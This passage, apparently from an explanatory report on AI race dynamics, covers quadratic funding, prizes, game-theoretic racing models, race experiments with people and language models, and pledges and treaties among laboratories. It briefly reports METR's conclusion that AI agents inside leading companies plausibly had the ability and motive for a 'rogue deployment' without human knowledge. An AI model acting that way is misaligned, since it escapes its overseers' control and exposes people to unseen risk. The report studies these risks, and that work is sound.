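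Buterin and colleagues' solution is to pay only a fraction α of the quadratic amount:

F = α(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)² + (1 – α)(c₁ + c₂ + …)

A hundred gifts of $1 bring a project $1,090 instead of $10,000 when α is 0.1. Donors who foresee the smaller match also give less. The table shows the results for the five laboratories, in millions of dollars.

| Rule | Laboratories give | Sponsor adds | Test receives | Benefit minus cost |
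|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donations alone | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Quadratic funding, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| Every gift doubled | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| Full quadratic funding | 5.0 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

The reduced match does little for a small group of laboratories but helps much more when a project has many beneficiaries. Without a match, 1,000 equal beneficiaries would stop donating when another dollar of funding would still be worth $1,000 to them combined. With α at 0.1, they would stop when that dollar would be worth about $10.

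A fixed pool also makes projects compete, since a gift to one reduces the match for the rest. *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding* (Pasquini, 2022) proposed keeping the gifts for a later round and dividing only the sponsor's pool, in proportion to the quadratic amounts. If donors know one another's preferences, this moves money towards the projects where the next dollar does the most good. But a project may gain less than a dollar when a donor gives it a dollar.

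Even with unlimited money, projects can depend on one another, as items on a ballot can. Suppose the deception test is useless without secure computers to run it on. Donors who expect nobody to fund the computers have no reason to pay for the test, and vice versa, so both can go unfunded even though everyone wants the pair. Buterin and colleagues suggest adding pledges that lapse unless enough others give. *Resourced Authority* (2026) draws on both quadratic funding and threshold pledges in a design for the public governance of AI agents.

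### One donor with a hundred names

False identities give a voter extra influence in quadratic voting, but here they can make a donor money. A donor who splits $100 among 100 false names turns it into $10,000 for the project. If the project is a front for the donor, the donor profits by $9,900, and still by $990 when α is 0.1.

Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief* reports that Gitcoin flagged 16,073 of the 44,886 contributors in its fourteenth round as false identities and removed their influence on the match, which it said saved $879,000. Many of them were after free tokens that they hoped projects would later give to donors, rather than the match. Gitcoin estimated that the true number of false identities was about 9,900, which would mean that at least 6,000 of the flagged accounts belonged to genuine donors. It attributed the excess partly to having cut human reviews from 12,000 to 3,000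 to save $10,000 to $15,000.

Identity checks don't stop real people from colluding. According to Buterin's *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, two people can take almost all of a matching pool if they put enough money into a fake project. If each contributes $1 million, the formula entitles them to a $2 million match.

As in quadratic voting, members of a larger pact have reason to cheat. In an example from Buterin and colleagues, 100 people each put $1,000 into a sham project with α at 0.1 and collect about $10,000 each. A member who secretly gives nothing still collects $9,801, ending up $801 better off than by contributing. This temptation to cheat is a weak protection against collusion if members can watch one another, which is easy on a public blockchain. Pasquini found that when members of a project team gave to other projects, the recipients reciprocated at least 20% of the gifts.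 Some of this may be honest admiration between people in the same field.

*Fair Decisions through Plurality* proves that quadratic funding pays too much when donors care about one another's gains. If each of the five laboratories valued a dollar gained by any other at ten cents, the test would receive $49 million. But firms in a race are more likely to resent helping their rivals. If each counted a rival's gain of a dollar as a ten-cent loss, the test would receive only $9 million.

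### Discounting donors who move together

The match is a sum over pairs of donors, with each pair contributing 2√(cᵢcⱼ), so the 100 donors of $1 form 4,950 pairs that earn $2 each. Buterin's remedy is to multiply each pair's match by M/(M + T), where T measures how much the two give to the same projects and M is a number the sponsor chooses. With M at $10, the pair who each put in $1 million get a match of just under $20.

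The same discount hardly affects the donor with 100 names. Each name gives only $1, so each pair of names still earns $1.82 in matching funds. The total match falls only from $9,900 to $9,000, so the sponsor still needs to check identities.

Gitcoin adopted a stronger discount, which counts agreement between groups instead of between individuals. Donors are grouped by the projects they support. For each pair of groups, the formula adds up each group's gifts to a project, leaving out donors who belong to both, and takes the square root of the product of the two sums. It weights each gift by the share of the donor's money that goes to the group's project. A hundred names that support only one project all fall into one group, so they attract no match. An earlier version discounted overlapping groups so heavily that every project received nearly the same amount.

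Between late 2023 and 2025, organisers chose the new formula, or a blend of it and the original, in 32 of 38 rounds, which paid out about $4 million. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* reports interviews with eight volunteers who managed rounds. Six said the original formula favoured popular projects too much. All eight thought the new one distributed money better, but four worried that it gave people less reason to take part. The sample is small, and one of the researchers worked part-time for Gitcoin while designing the formula.

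The discount can also hurt projects with genuine support. In Giveth's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (2025), a project that ranked 5th in donations and 13th in number of donors came 28th in matching. Only nine of its donations qualified for a match, and four of those came from people who had supported no other project.

### What the rounds have funded

Gitcoin's founder, Owocki, counts $72 million in funding for open-source software and other public goods over Gitcoin's first 15 rounds (*gtc retrospective*, 2026). The table compares Gitcoin's first round with two from 2025. The blockchain organisations ENS and Octant sponsored one of the 2025 rounds (*ENS x Octant Public Goods Round Results & Wrap-up*, 2025). The October figures come from Gitcoin and cover two pools that Giveth ran.

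| Round | Sponsors' pool | Public donations | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gitcoin, February 2019 | $25,000 | about $13,000 | 200 |
| ENS and Octant, March 2025 | $80,000 | $28,890 | 744 |
| Gitcoin, October 2025 | $300,000 | $36,657 | about 1,286 |

In October 2025 the sponsors put in about $8 for every dollar donated. The donors were therefore mostly directing other people's money, and nobody has shown that they directed it better than a panel of experts would have. In one pool, the money was concentrated in analytics and other visible tools, and Gitcoin concluded that quadratic funding alone was "insufficient for reaching deeper, less visible layers" of infrastructure. Much AI safety work is also less visible. Owocki now describes the market for funding public goods as "on life support", partly because investors have moved their money to AI.

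### Paying for results

Donors in a quadratic round have to guess which projects will succeed. Retroactive funding pays for work after it has proved useful, when it is easier to judge. Gitcoin ran both methods side by side in April 2025, for projects at different stages (Gitcoin, 2026). Teams still need money to start, so the *GG24 Public Goods Tooling Development Round*, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026, combined advance grants with later rewards. Twelve projects shared $81,800 at the start, and a nine-member council had $60,000 to reward results.

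A retroactive funder can reward success but cannot penalise harm, as *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* points out. Suppose a team could release an AI security tool that is equally likely to do $1 million of good or, if attackers use it, $5 million of damage. If the funder pays the full value of any benefit, the team expects to earn $500,000 from a release that costs society $2 million on average.

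With a prize, unlike a retroactive award, the sponsor names the result in advance. A government might offer $10 million for the first reliable way of detecting hidden goals in a set of AI models. It pays nothing if everyone fails. But competing teams have a reason to hide partial results from one another, and the winner's method may work only on the models in the contest.

*How to start an advance market commitment* describes such a commitment as a promise to buy or subsidise something if someone can invent and produce it. The Belfer Center's *Using Advance Market Commitments for Public Purpose Technology Development* (2021) recommends that governments use them to draw on private industry at less risk to themselves.

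Suppose a government promises to pay $20,000 each for 1,000 devices that show inspectors how much computing a data centre has done. Developing the device costs $12 million, and making each one costs $5,000. Success would earn a firm $15 million before development costs, so it will try only if it thinks its chance of success is above 80%. At a price of $29,000, that threshold falls to 50%. Firms must also trust the government not to demand a lower price once they have spent the $12 million.

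This works for a device the buyer can specify exactly, but much less well for open-ended research into how models work internally. A government can also build what it needs. IFP, a think tank, recommends a consortium of government and industry to develop and deploy technology for verifying AI agreements.

### Adding without restraining

Rivals don't have to agree to this funding. One government can pay for a deception test and publish it, and laboratories in other countries can use it without signing an agreement. Quadratic funding also meets the participation constraint for donors, since Buterin and colleagues prove that a dollar given through their mechanism, even with a reduced match, adds at least as much to a project as a dollar given directly. Funding without rivals' agreement may be enough for defensive software, because a patched program is safer whatever a rival laboratory does.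 Gitcoin planned a 2026 round that would probably concentrate on defensive technology, according to *Gitcoin 2026 Strategy*.

Publishing all safety research is not always wise, because some of it also makes models more capable. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* warns of a tension between sharing safety advances and limiting the spread of capabilities with military uses. Quadratic funding accounts for this danger only if donors understand it and care about the people it would affect.

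No one is obliged to use a free test, either. A laboratory that fears losing its lead can skip the test, or use it to release models sooner at the same level of risk. Buterin and colleagues describe a version of quadratic funding in which people can also pay to reduce a project's subsidy. But investors and customers pay for frontier models, so there is no subsidy to reduce.

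## When rivals slow down of their own accord

How a laboratory uses a free safety test depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from these answers.

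The answers don't fit the prisoner's dilemma that Axios described, in which a firm races whatever its rivals do. A firm that would stop if the others did is in a coordination game, where all firms racing and all firms stopping are both Nash equilibria. Convincing each firm that the others will stop may then be enough to end the race, whereas firms in a prisoner's dilemma would keep racing anyway.

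Remarks on a conference stage are weak evidence of which game the laboratories are playing, so economists have tried to work it out from the profits and risks.

### Races that firms can watch

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early formal model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides once how much safety to give up for speed. Adding teams or making them more hostile to each other can increase the danger. More surprisingly, so can information about how capable the teams are. For example, two teams that know they are equally capable each have a reason to be slightly less careful than the other.

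In that model, each team decides only once, so it can't watch a rival and respond. Fudenberg and Koh's July 2026 model lets firms respond to each other. Two firms advance at the same speed until each chooses to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The chance of a disaster depends only on the more advanced firm, and a disaster ends both firms' profits.

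Suppose each firm sees immediately when the other stops. At some level of technology, a firm would stop if its rival were frozen at the same level, because the profit from pulling ahead no longer justifies the risk. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the firms never go past this level in equilibrium. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too, because the rival no longer has to worry about being overtaken. The argument also works with more than two firms.

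Information about rivals therefore increased the danger in the 2016 model but reduces it here, because firms can now reward a rival's restraint by holding back themselves. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster strikes can become an equilibrium again.

Trust matters as well. Suppose each firm suspects that the other may be a fanatic who will never stop. The results depend on how strong the suspicion is:

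- When trust is low, the firms race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- When trust is moderate, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria.
- When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race for ever.

At moderate trust, faster news about whether a rival has stopped can temporarily make things worse. A firm then loses little by continuing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, and if both do this, neither stops first.

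### Two firms and a moving safety line

Firms that pace themselves keep developing instead of stopping for good. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models two firms that can each choose any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

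While the leading firm is at or below the threshold, there is no risk. Once it is above, a disaster can strike at any moment, at a rate (the hazard) that can rise with the gap. Before a disaster, firm i with capability A(i) and a rival with capability A(j) earns profits at the rate

exp( αA(i) – βA(j) )

where α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β, which is smaller, how much its rival's progress lowers them.

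In a worked example, let g be 0.5, α 0.3 and β 0.2, and let the firms discount future profits at r = 20% a year. If both race, their profits grow at α – β, or 10% a year. If both keep pace with safety, profits grow at half that rate, but there is no risk. Suppose for now that the hazard is a constant λ whenever the leader is above the threshold. Starting level at the threshold, each firm's expected profits, as a multiple of its current annual profit, are

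pacing together: 1 / (r – g(α – β))

racing together: 1 / (r – (α – β) + λ)

Pacing is worth more when

λ > (1 – g)(α – β)

which is 5% a year in the example. Pacing together costs each firm five percentage points of annual growth, so it is worthwhile if it removes a hazard of more than 5% a year.

That comparison doesn't show that the firms will pace. Consider a firm slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. If the leader keeps to the safety threshold for a while, it gives up as much progress as before, but its rival gives up none. The leader's loss is now (1 – g)α, or 15% a year, so racing is still its best response unless the hazard is above 15%.

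| Hazard above the threshold | Value of pacing together | Value of racing together | Is pacing an equilibrium? | Is always racing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 6.7 | 8.3 | No | Yes |
| 10% a year | 6.7 | 5.0 | Yes | Yes |
| 20% a year | 6.7 | 3.3 | Yes | No |

Pacing thus becomes an equilibrium at a hazard of 5%, the same level at which the firms begin to prefer joint pacing, but racing also remains an equilibrium until the hazard reaches 15%. Between those levels, both firms would be better off pacing, but they may race anyway because each expects the other to. Even a small loss from slowing down alone can keep them racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's simulations, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up only 1.5% worse off than if it had raced.

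When risk varies with the gap, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as it is under the varying risk. Above the upper cutoff, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, though equilibria with some racing may remain. Fudenberg and Koh call this region "pacing only", but that label is based on a comparison of just two strategies.

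Firms can keep pacing without a contract. In one arrangement, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader decides when to wait for it. Once the firms are level at the threshold, both advance only as fast as safety does. In a simpler arrangement, each firm paces as long as the other does, and after any breach both race permanently. If the hazard is below the upper cutoff, the threat to race is credible, and this simpler arrangement works if and only if both firms prefer pacing.

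Firms that are already far above the threshold may not slow down at all. They would have to pause until safety caught up, giving up growth while still running the risk. In the example with a 10% hazard, two evenly matched firms prefer to pause only if safety can catch up within about 2.3 years. Otherwise they race, even under the pacing strategy. Voluntary restraint may therefore become impossible if the firms wait too long to begin.

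### Why faster safety research is not enough

Firms lose less by pacing when safety research is faster. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, the cutoffs fall from 5% and 15% to 1% and 3%. With a constant hazard, the cutoffs approach zero as safety research approaches the firms' full speed, so fast enough safety research would always end the racing equilibrium.

That conclusion depends on a small gap being as hazardous as a large one. If the hazard is instead proportional to the gap, faster safety research also makes racing less dangerous by keeping the gap smaller. Let one unit of capability be what a firm can add in a year at full speed. When g is 0.5, always racing is an equilibrium if each unit of gap adds less than about 10 percentage points to the annual hazard. As g approaches 1, that cutoff falls to 3 points but no further. If each unit added 2 points, always racing would remain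 an equilibrium at any pace of safety research short of full speed.

Safety projects that a government or philanthropist can fund without rivals' consent would therefore help, because they widen the range of risks at which pacing is possible. But the firms may still race because each expects the other to.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh extend the model so that a new capability becomes visible, earns money and creates risk only after a delay of L years. A firm that secretly races during that time gains a lead of (1 – g)L before its rival can respond, and keeps it even if the rival then races too. With a constant hazard, the worked example gives these limits:

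| Hazard above the threshold | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 6% a year | 8 months |
| 8% a year | 2.2 years |
| 10% a year | 4.1 years |
| 15% a year or more | Any delay |

Secrecy does most damage when the firms only slightly prefer pacing, because a small hidden lead is then enough to tempt them.

In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, showed how much progress can be hidden after studying Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks at the company's invitation. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. The acceleration came from unreleased models, three of which had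 finished training between July and October.

The blogger thezvi noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who looked only at public models could have argued that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. A rival relying on public models could have made the same mistake.

Acceleration also changes the incentives. Suppose AI doubles the firms' top speed in the worked example but doesn't speed up safety research. Racing together then adds 20% a year to profits while pacing still adds 5%, so the firms prefer pacing only if the hazard is above 15%, up from 5%. The lead a firm can hide with each year of secrecy also triples. If AI doubled the speed of safety research as well, the cutoff would be 10%. Faster development may also raise the hazard, so acceleration could make the firms either more or less willing to pace.

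The model understates the problem in one respect, because it assumes that unreleased systems create no risk. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents used inside leading companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. A laboratory could therefore expose its rivals to danger before they knew it had moved ahead.

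Fudenberg and Koh suggest firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through evaluators based inside the company. But disclosure can also speed up a race. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, defended the company's heavy redactions to METR's report by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster. To respond to a breach, rivals need to know how fast a laboratory is moving, but not the methods it uses. METR's report came close to separating the two, though it covered only one company. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that the redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates.

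### Racing for a prize that isn't worth the risk

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, the firms keep earning profits side by side. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studied a race that ends when one of two players deploys artificial general intelligence, with most of the prize going to that player. Let V be the value of the technology, π the chance that it is safe, S the share of the prize that goes to the player who comes second, I the cost of deployment and D the damage that each player suffers in a catastrophe. Then

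the leader gets (1 – S)πV – (1 – π)D – I

the follower gets SπV – (1 – π)D

The expected damage, (1 – π)D, appears in both lines. A player choosing between leading and following therefore ignores it, and prefers to lead when V is above

I / ((1 – 2S)π)

But leading has a positive expected value only when V is above

(I + (1 – π)D) / ((1 – S)π)

When V is between these two amounts, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", each player would rather deploy first than second even though deploying loses money on average. The condition Tan prints for this region to exist does not follow from the two thresholds. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, gives the correct one:

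D > IS / ((1 – 2S)(1 – π))

Suppose deployment costs $10 billion and is 80% likely to be safe, the follower gets a tenth of the prize, and a catastrophe would cost each player $200 billion. The condition requires damage of only $6.25 billion, and the suicide region covers technology values from $15.6 billion to $69.4 billion. If the technology is worth $50 billion, the leader can expect to lose $14 billion and the follower $36 billion, so each would rather lead than follow. Doubling the damage to $400 billion adds $40 billion to both losses, which leaves the advantage of leading at $22 billion, and raises the upper limit of the suicide region to $125 billion.

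Tan argues that nuclear deterrence is different because a country that refrains from attacking can expect to survive. In the AI race, waiting gives no protection from a rival's mistake.

Tan concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. This conclusion assumes that if one player waits, the other will deploy. If neither deploys, each gets zero, which is better than losing $14 billion, so neither would want to deploy if it were confident that the other would wait. Tan cites a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable when the cost of misaligned AI exceeds the first mover's advantage. Tan replies that this result applies to the choice before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way each player expects the other to press on. But the players would need to change that expectation, and Fudenberg and Koh's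 results suggest they can if they see each other's moves in time.

If the technology were worth $80 billion, expecting the other player to wait would not be enough to make a player wait. A player who deployed would expect to gain $7.6 billion even if the other was certain to wait. But the other would expect to lose $33.6 billion, so deployment would still make the two worse off in total. In this example, a player's own interest conflicts with the joint interest in this way whenever the technology is worth between $69.4 billion and $112.5 billion.

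Players who think they are more careful than their rivals have another reason to race. If the follower gets nothing, this belief increases the advantage of leading by the damage from a catastrophe times the difference in safety. A larger potential catastrophe therefore makes racing more attractive to these players. If the damage would be $200 billion, a player who thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's 70% sees an extra $20 billion advantage in leading.

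Tan also warns that transparency could backfire near the end of the race. While a rival is far behind, inspections let the leader take its time. But a trailing rival that learns the leader is about to deploy may rush to release an unsafe system first.

### People in a race game

Theory can show which outcomes are stable, but not which one people will reach. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

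The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last, for an average of nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they tied. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

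The table shows what a player could expect to earn in a nine-round race.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Safe | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| The player chooses Unsafe once, the rival never | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |

At the two higher risks, both players do much better if they always choose Safe. But a single Unsafe round is enough to win the whole prize if the rival doesn't respond, so continued safe play depends on each player expecting the other to respond to Unsafe with Unsafe.

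The share of Unsafe choices was almost identical at maximum risks of 60% and 90%, and people's attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. The researchers had instead predicted that people would be more careful at 90% and that those who disliked risk would choose Unsafe less often.

They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that players responded to their rivals. When the two were level and a player had just chosen Safe, the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. Falling behind also seemed to encourage risk. After a round in which both had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant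 when they left out first-round choices.

The patterns fit the idea that unsafe behaviour spreads because people copy it, but they are weaker evidence than the failed predictions, because the researchers found them after seeing the data. Earlier rounds also influenced both players' later choices, so the figures don't isolate the effect of a single move. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much competition added to the risk-taking. Setbacks also hurt only the player who suffered them, unlike a serious AI accident, which could hurt everyone.

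Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which successful strategies spread. When selection was strong, always choosing Unsafe did best at a maximum risk of 10%. At 60%, the best strategy was to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90%, it was to start with Safe and then copy. Two players who follow the 60% strategy choose Unsafe throughout, while two who follow the 90% strategy choose Safe throughout. The first move, and what each player expects it to be, can therefore determine the whole race.

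### Language models in the same game

AI agents may eventually advise laboratories or negotiate for them, so their behaviour in such races matters too. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the game against copies of themselves and compared them with the human players. The table shows how often each chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

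| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Runs of the same model varied much less than individual people did. Claude Opus 5, for example, chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Describing the company's executive in the prompt as very risk-seeking instead of very cautious raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The results are therefore weak evidence about any fixed attitude to safety the models might have.

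It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a separate, small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those about how a move would change the state of the race and 17% of those about expected payoffs. When the researchers gave it the correct consequences of each move, its share of Unsafe choices rose from 52% to 61%.

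GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time in races with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. The rate didn't rise steadily with the number of rivals, but this isn't a fair test of the 2016 prediction, because the payoffs and prompt length also changed with the number of players.

### Changing expectations or changing payoffs

A shared expectation that firms will slow down is enough to make them do so when each firm would slow down if it were sure the others would, and can see soon enough whether they have. In the example with a constant hazard, these conditions hold when the hazard is between 5% and 15% a year and the delay in detecting a breach is short enough. A government could then do a lot to bring about a slowdown by naming a date and a pace and regularly publishing measurements of each laboratory's progress, even if it did nothing to make racing less profitable.

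Better forecasts could also help. If firms believe the hazard is 3% when the best available estimate is 10%, they will race until they change their minds. Convincing them of the higher estimate would make pacing possible but would not guarantee it, since racing is still an equilibrium at 10%.

When firms would race even with full information and complete confidence in their rivals, their payoffs have to change to slow them down. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model count only their own lost profits, so they prefer racing at a hazard of 2% a year, which a society whose members would be among the casualties might find intolerable. Payoffs also have to change in Tan's race when the technology is worth $80 billion, because one player gains by deploying at the other's expense.

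Payoffs may also have to change when firms suspect that a rival will never stop, or when a leader won't give up its lead. Under the pacing strategy, the leader waits while the follower catches up. Donald Trump has said that the United States is leading and so has no reason to cooperate with China, which suggests that the country would refuse to wait, at least while its government believes the risk is small.

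A short slowdown that everyone can observe would show which situation the firms are in more reliably than asking them, because a firm that wants its rivals to slow down will say that it would join them whether or not it means to. In the worked example, a leader that slowed down alone for a month would lose a little over 1% of its later profits, before counting the benefit of avoiding a month's risk. If its rivals slowed down too, a shared expectation that everyone would do so might be enough. If they raced ahead, the designer would need pledges, fees or inspections to change what they stood to gain.

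## Commitments that rivals will join and keep

Every voting and payment rule described so far relies on someone to enforce the result, and nobody can enforce it on both the United States and China. A slowdown that includes both countries must therefore leave each government better off joining, and still better off complying once the other has joined.

A developer can start by making its promise conditional on what its rivals do. The Anthropic Institute wrote in 2026 that the company expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026) recalls in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a 2023 open letter with tens of thousands of signatures asked every laboratory to pause training for six months, unconditionally. No laboratory paused, because none could be confident that the others would. An assurance contract makes a conditional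 promise precise by stating how many others must sign before anyone has to act.

### A pledge among five laboratories

Suppose five laboratories each choose whether to slow down or race. A laboratory that slows down gains 10 if at least four of the five slow down, and loses 6 otherwise. A laboratory that races gains 13 if the other four slow down, and 0 otherwise.

Each cell in the table gives a laboratory's result if it slows (or signs a pledge to slow), followed by its result if it doesn't. Laboratories race if they don't sign, and all of them race if the pledge fails to take effect.

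| Others who slow or sign | No pledge | Pledge binds at four signers | Pledge binds at five signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | –6 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 3 | +10 / 0 | +10 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 4 | +10 / +13 | +10 / +13 | +10 / 0 |

Without a pledge, a laboratory that slows loses 6 if too few others do the same. A laboratory that expects at most three others to slow will join them only if it puts the chance of exactly three above 37.5%. A pledge that binds only once four laboratories have signed removes the risk of that loss, because nobody has to slow until then. But a laboratory that expects the other four to sign would rather stay out and get 13.

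The damage from this free-riding depends on how tempting it is to race alone. If the laboratories decide simultaneously and cannot agree on who stays out, there is an equilibrium in which each signs with a probability of 93%, because it has too much to lose if its refusal makes the pledge fail. The pledge then fails 4% of the time. If racing alone brought 30 instead of 13, as it might for a firm that could capture the whole market, each would sign with a probability of 67% and the pledge would fail 54% of the time.

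A pledge that takes effect only if all five laboratories sign ends the free-riding, because a laboratory that refuses gets no benefit from it. It also gives every laboratory a veto. If each has a 10% chance of refusing for reasons of its own, such as a new chief executive or an urgent need for revenue, all five sign only 59% of the time, whereas at least four sign 92% of the time. The last to sign could also demand payment from the other four, who stand to gain a total of 40.

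Both pledges can fail because nobody expects them to succeed. A lone signature changes nothing, so a laboratory that expects the others to ignore the pledge has no reason to sign. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy called the dominant assurance contract, in which a sponsor pays the signers if too few people sign. Suppose a sponsor promises 1 to each signer if the five-signer pledge fails. A laboratory that signs then gets 1 if any other laboratory refuses and 10 if none does, while one that refuses gets 0, so signing is the best choice whatever the others do. If all five sign, the sponsor pays nothing.

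The bonus doesn't stop free-riding on the four-signer pledge, where 13 still beats 10. It also makes signatures less informative. A laboratory that would lose 5 from a slowdown might sign to collect the bonus if it thought the chance of all the others signing was below one in six.

### Treaties without an enforcer

The analysis so far depends on the pledge being binding. Once all five laboratories have signed, each can still gain an extra 3 by breaking the pledge while the others keep it. A court could prevent that within one country, but between countries the treaty itself has to make leaving unattractive.

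In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Scott Barrett calls a treaty self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, given that the members will then do whatever is best for them as a group. He found that such treaties attract many members mainly when there is little to gain from cooperation.

A simplified version of his model shows why. In it, ten countries can each slow AI development. A country that slows loses 10, but every country, including itself, gains 4. No country slows alone, because it would lose 10 to gain 4. Two countries wouldn't slow together either, because each would gain only 8, but three would each gain 12, for a net gain of 2. If one of the three left, the other two would stop slowing and it would lose its net gain of 2, so it stays. A country outside the group gains 12 without slowing. If it joined, it would gain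 16 but lose 10, leaving it with only 6, so it stays out.

| Benefit to every country when one slows | Members of the treaty | Total gain if all ten slowed | Total gain from the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 9 | 20 | 18 |
| 4 | 3 | 300 | 90 |
| 6 | 2 | 500 | 100 |

The more each country's restraint helps the others, the fewer countries a treaty needs to be worthwhile, and the more countries can free-ride.

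The five laboratories face the same problem. A group of four is self-enforcing because any member that left would end the slowdown. A group of five is not self-enforcing, because if one laboratory left, the other four would each still gain 10 by continuing to slow. They could threaten to race if it left, but it would have little reason to believe them.

Cooperation is more promising for frontier AI than for climate change in one respect, because the United States and China do most of the development. In a pact between them to slow down, neither can free-ride if the other will resume racing as soon as it detects a breach. Both must still prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race and be able to detect breaches.

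Members can also penalize those that stay outside the treaty. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined, and Barrett credits these restrictions with much of its success. Four laboratories, or the governments behind them, could deny a fifth something worth more than 3, such as public contracts or advanced chips. Refusing to sell chips costs the seller money, so the threat works only if outsiders believe that the members would accept the loss.

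### Sharing the prize

Members can instead make winning less valuable. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause, under which AI firms promise in advance to give away a large part of any extraordinary profits. In a race, the loser could benefit from the winner's promise.

Tan's model of a race to deploy shows how large the loser's share would have to be. In the earlier example with technology worth $80 billion, the player who came second got a tenth of the prize, and deploying paid even if the rival was certain to wait. If S is the second player's share, the expected gain from deploying in that case, in billions of dollars, is

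64(1 – S) – 50

where 64 is the technology's value times the chance that it is safe, and 50 is the cost of deployment plus the expected damage. The gain turns negative when S passes 22%. Two players who trust each other to wait would then both wait. A player who expects its rival to deploy still prefers to go first, unless S is above 42%. Beyond that point coming second is better than coming first, and neither player deploys until the technology becomes safer or more valuable.

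Collecting the money is difficult because the winner has to pay after it has become richer and perhaps stronger than anyone who might try to make it pay. Firms in one country could sign an enforceable contract or exchange shares beforehand, but a state that had won a decisive advantage could refuse to pay. Kapelko lists windfall clauses among the measures that need an outside authority with the power to coerce, and sets out to design a measure that works without one.

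### A matchmaker that charges for cooperation

In Kapelko's scheme, a matchmaker finds laboratories that could profit from sharing computing power, datasets or research results that don't bear directly on their competition. It charges a fee for each deal and spends it on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Laboratories take part voluntarily because arranging such deals alone is expensive. They would have to find matching assets, agree on who owns the results, draft contracts without revealing secrets, and check that the other side complied.

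Kapelko's conditions for participation are that:

- the fee is lower than the cost of arranging the deal directly;
- the fee is lower than the joint gain from the deal;
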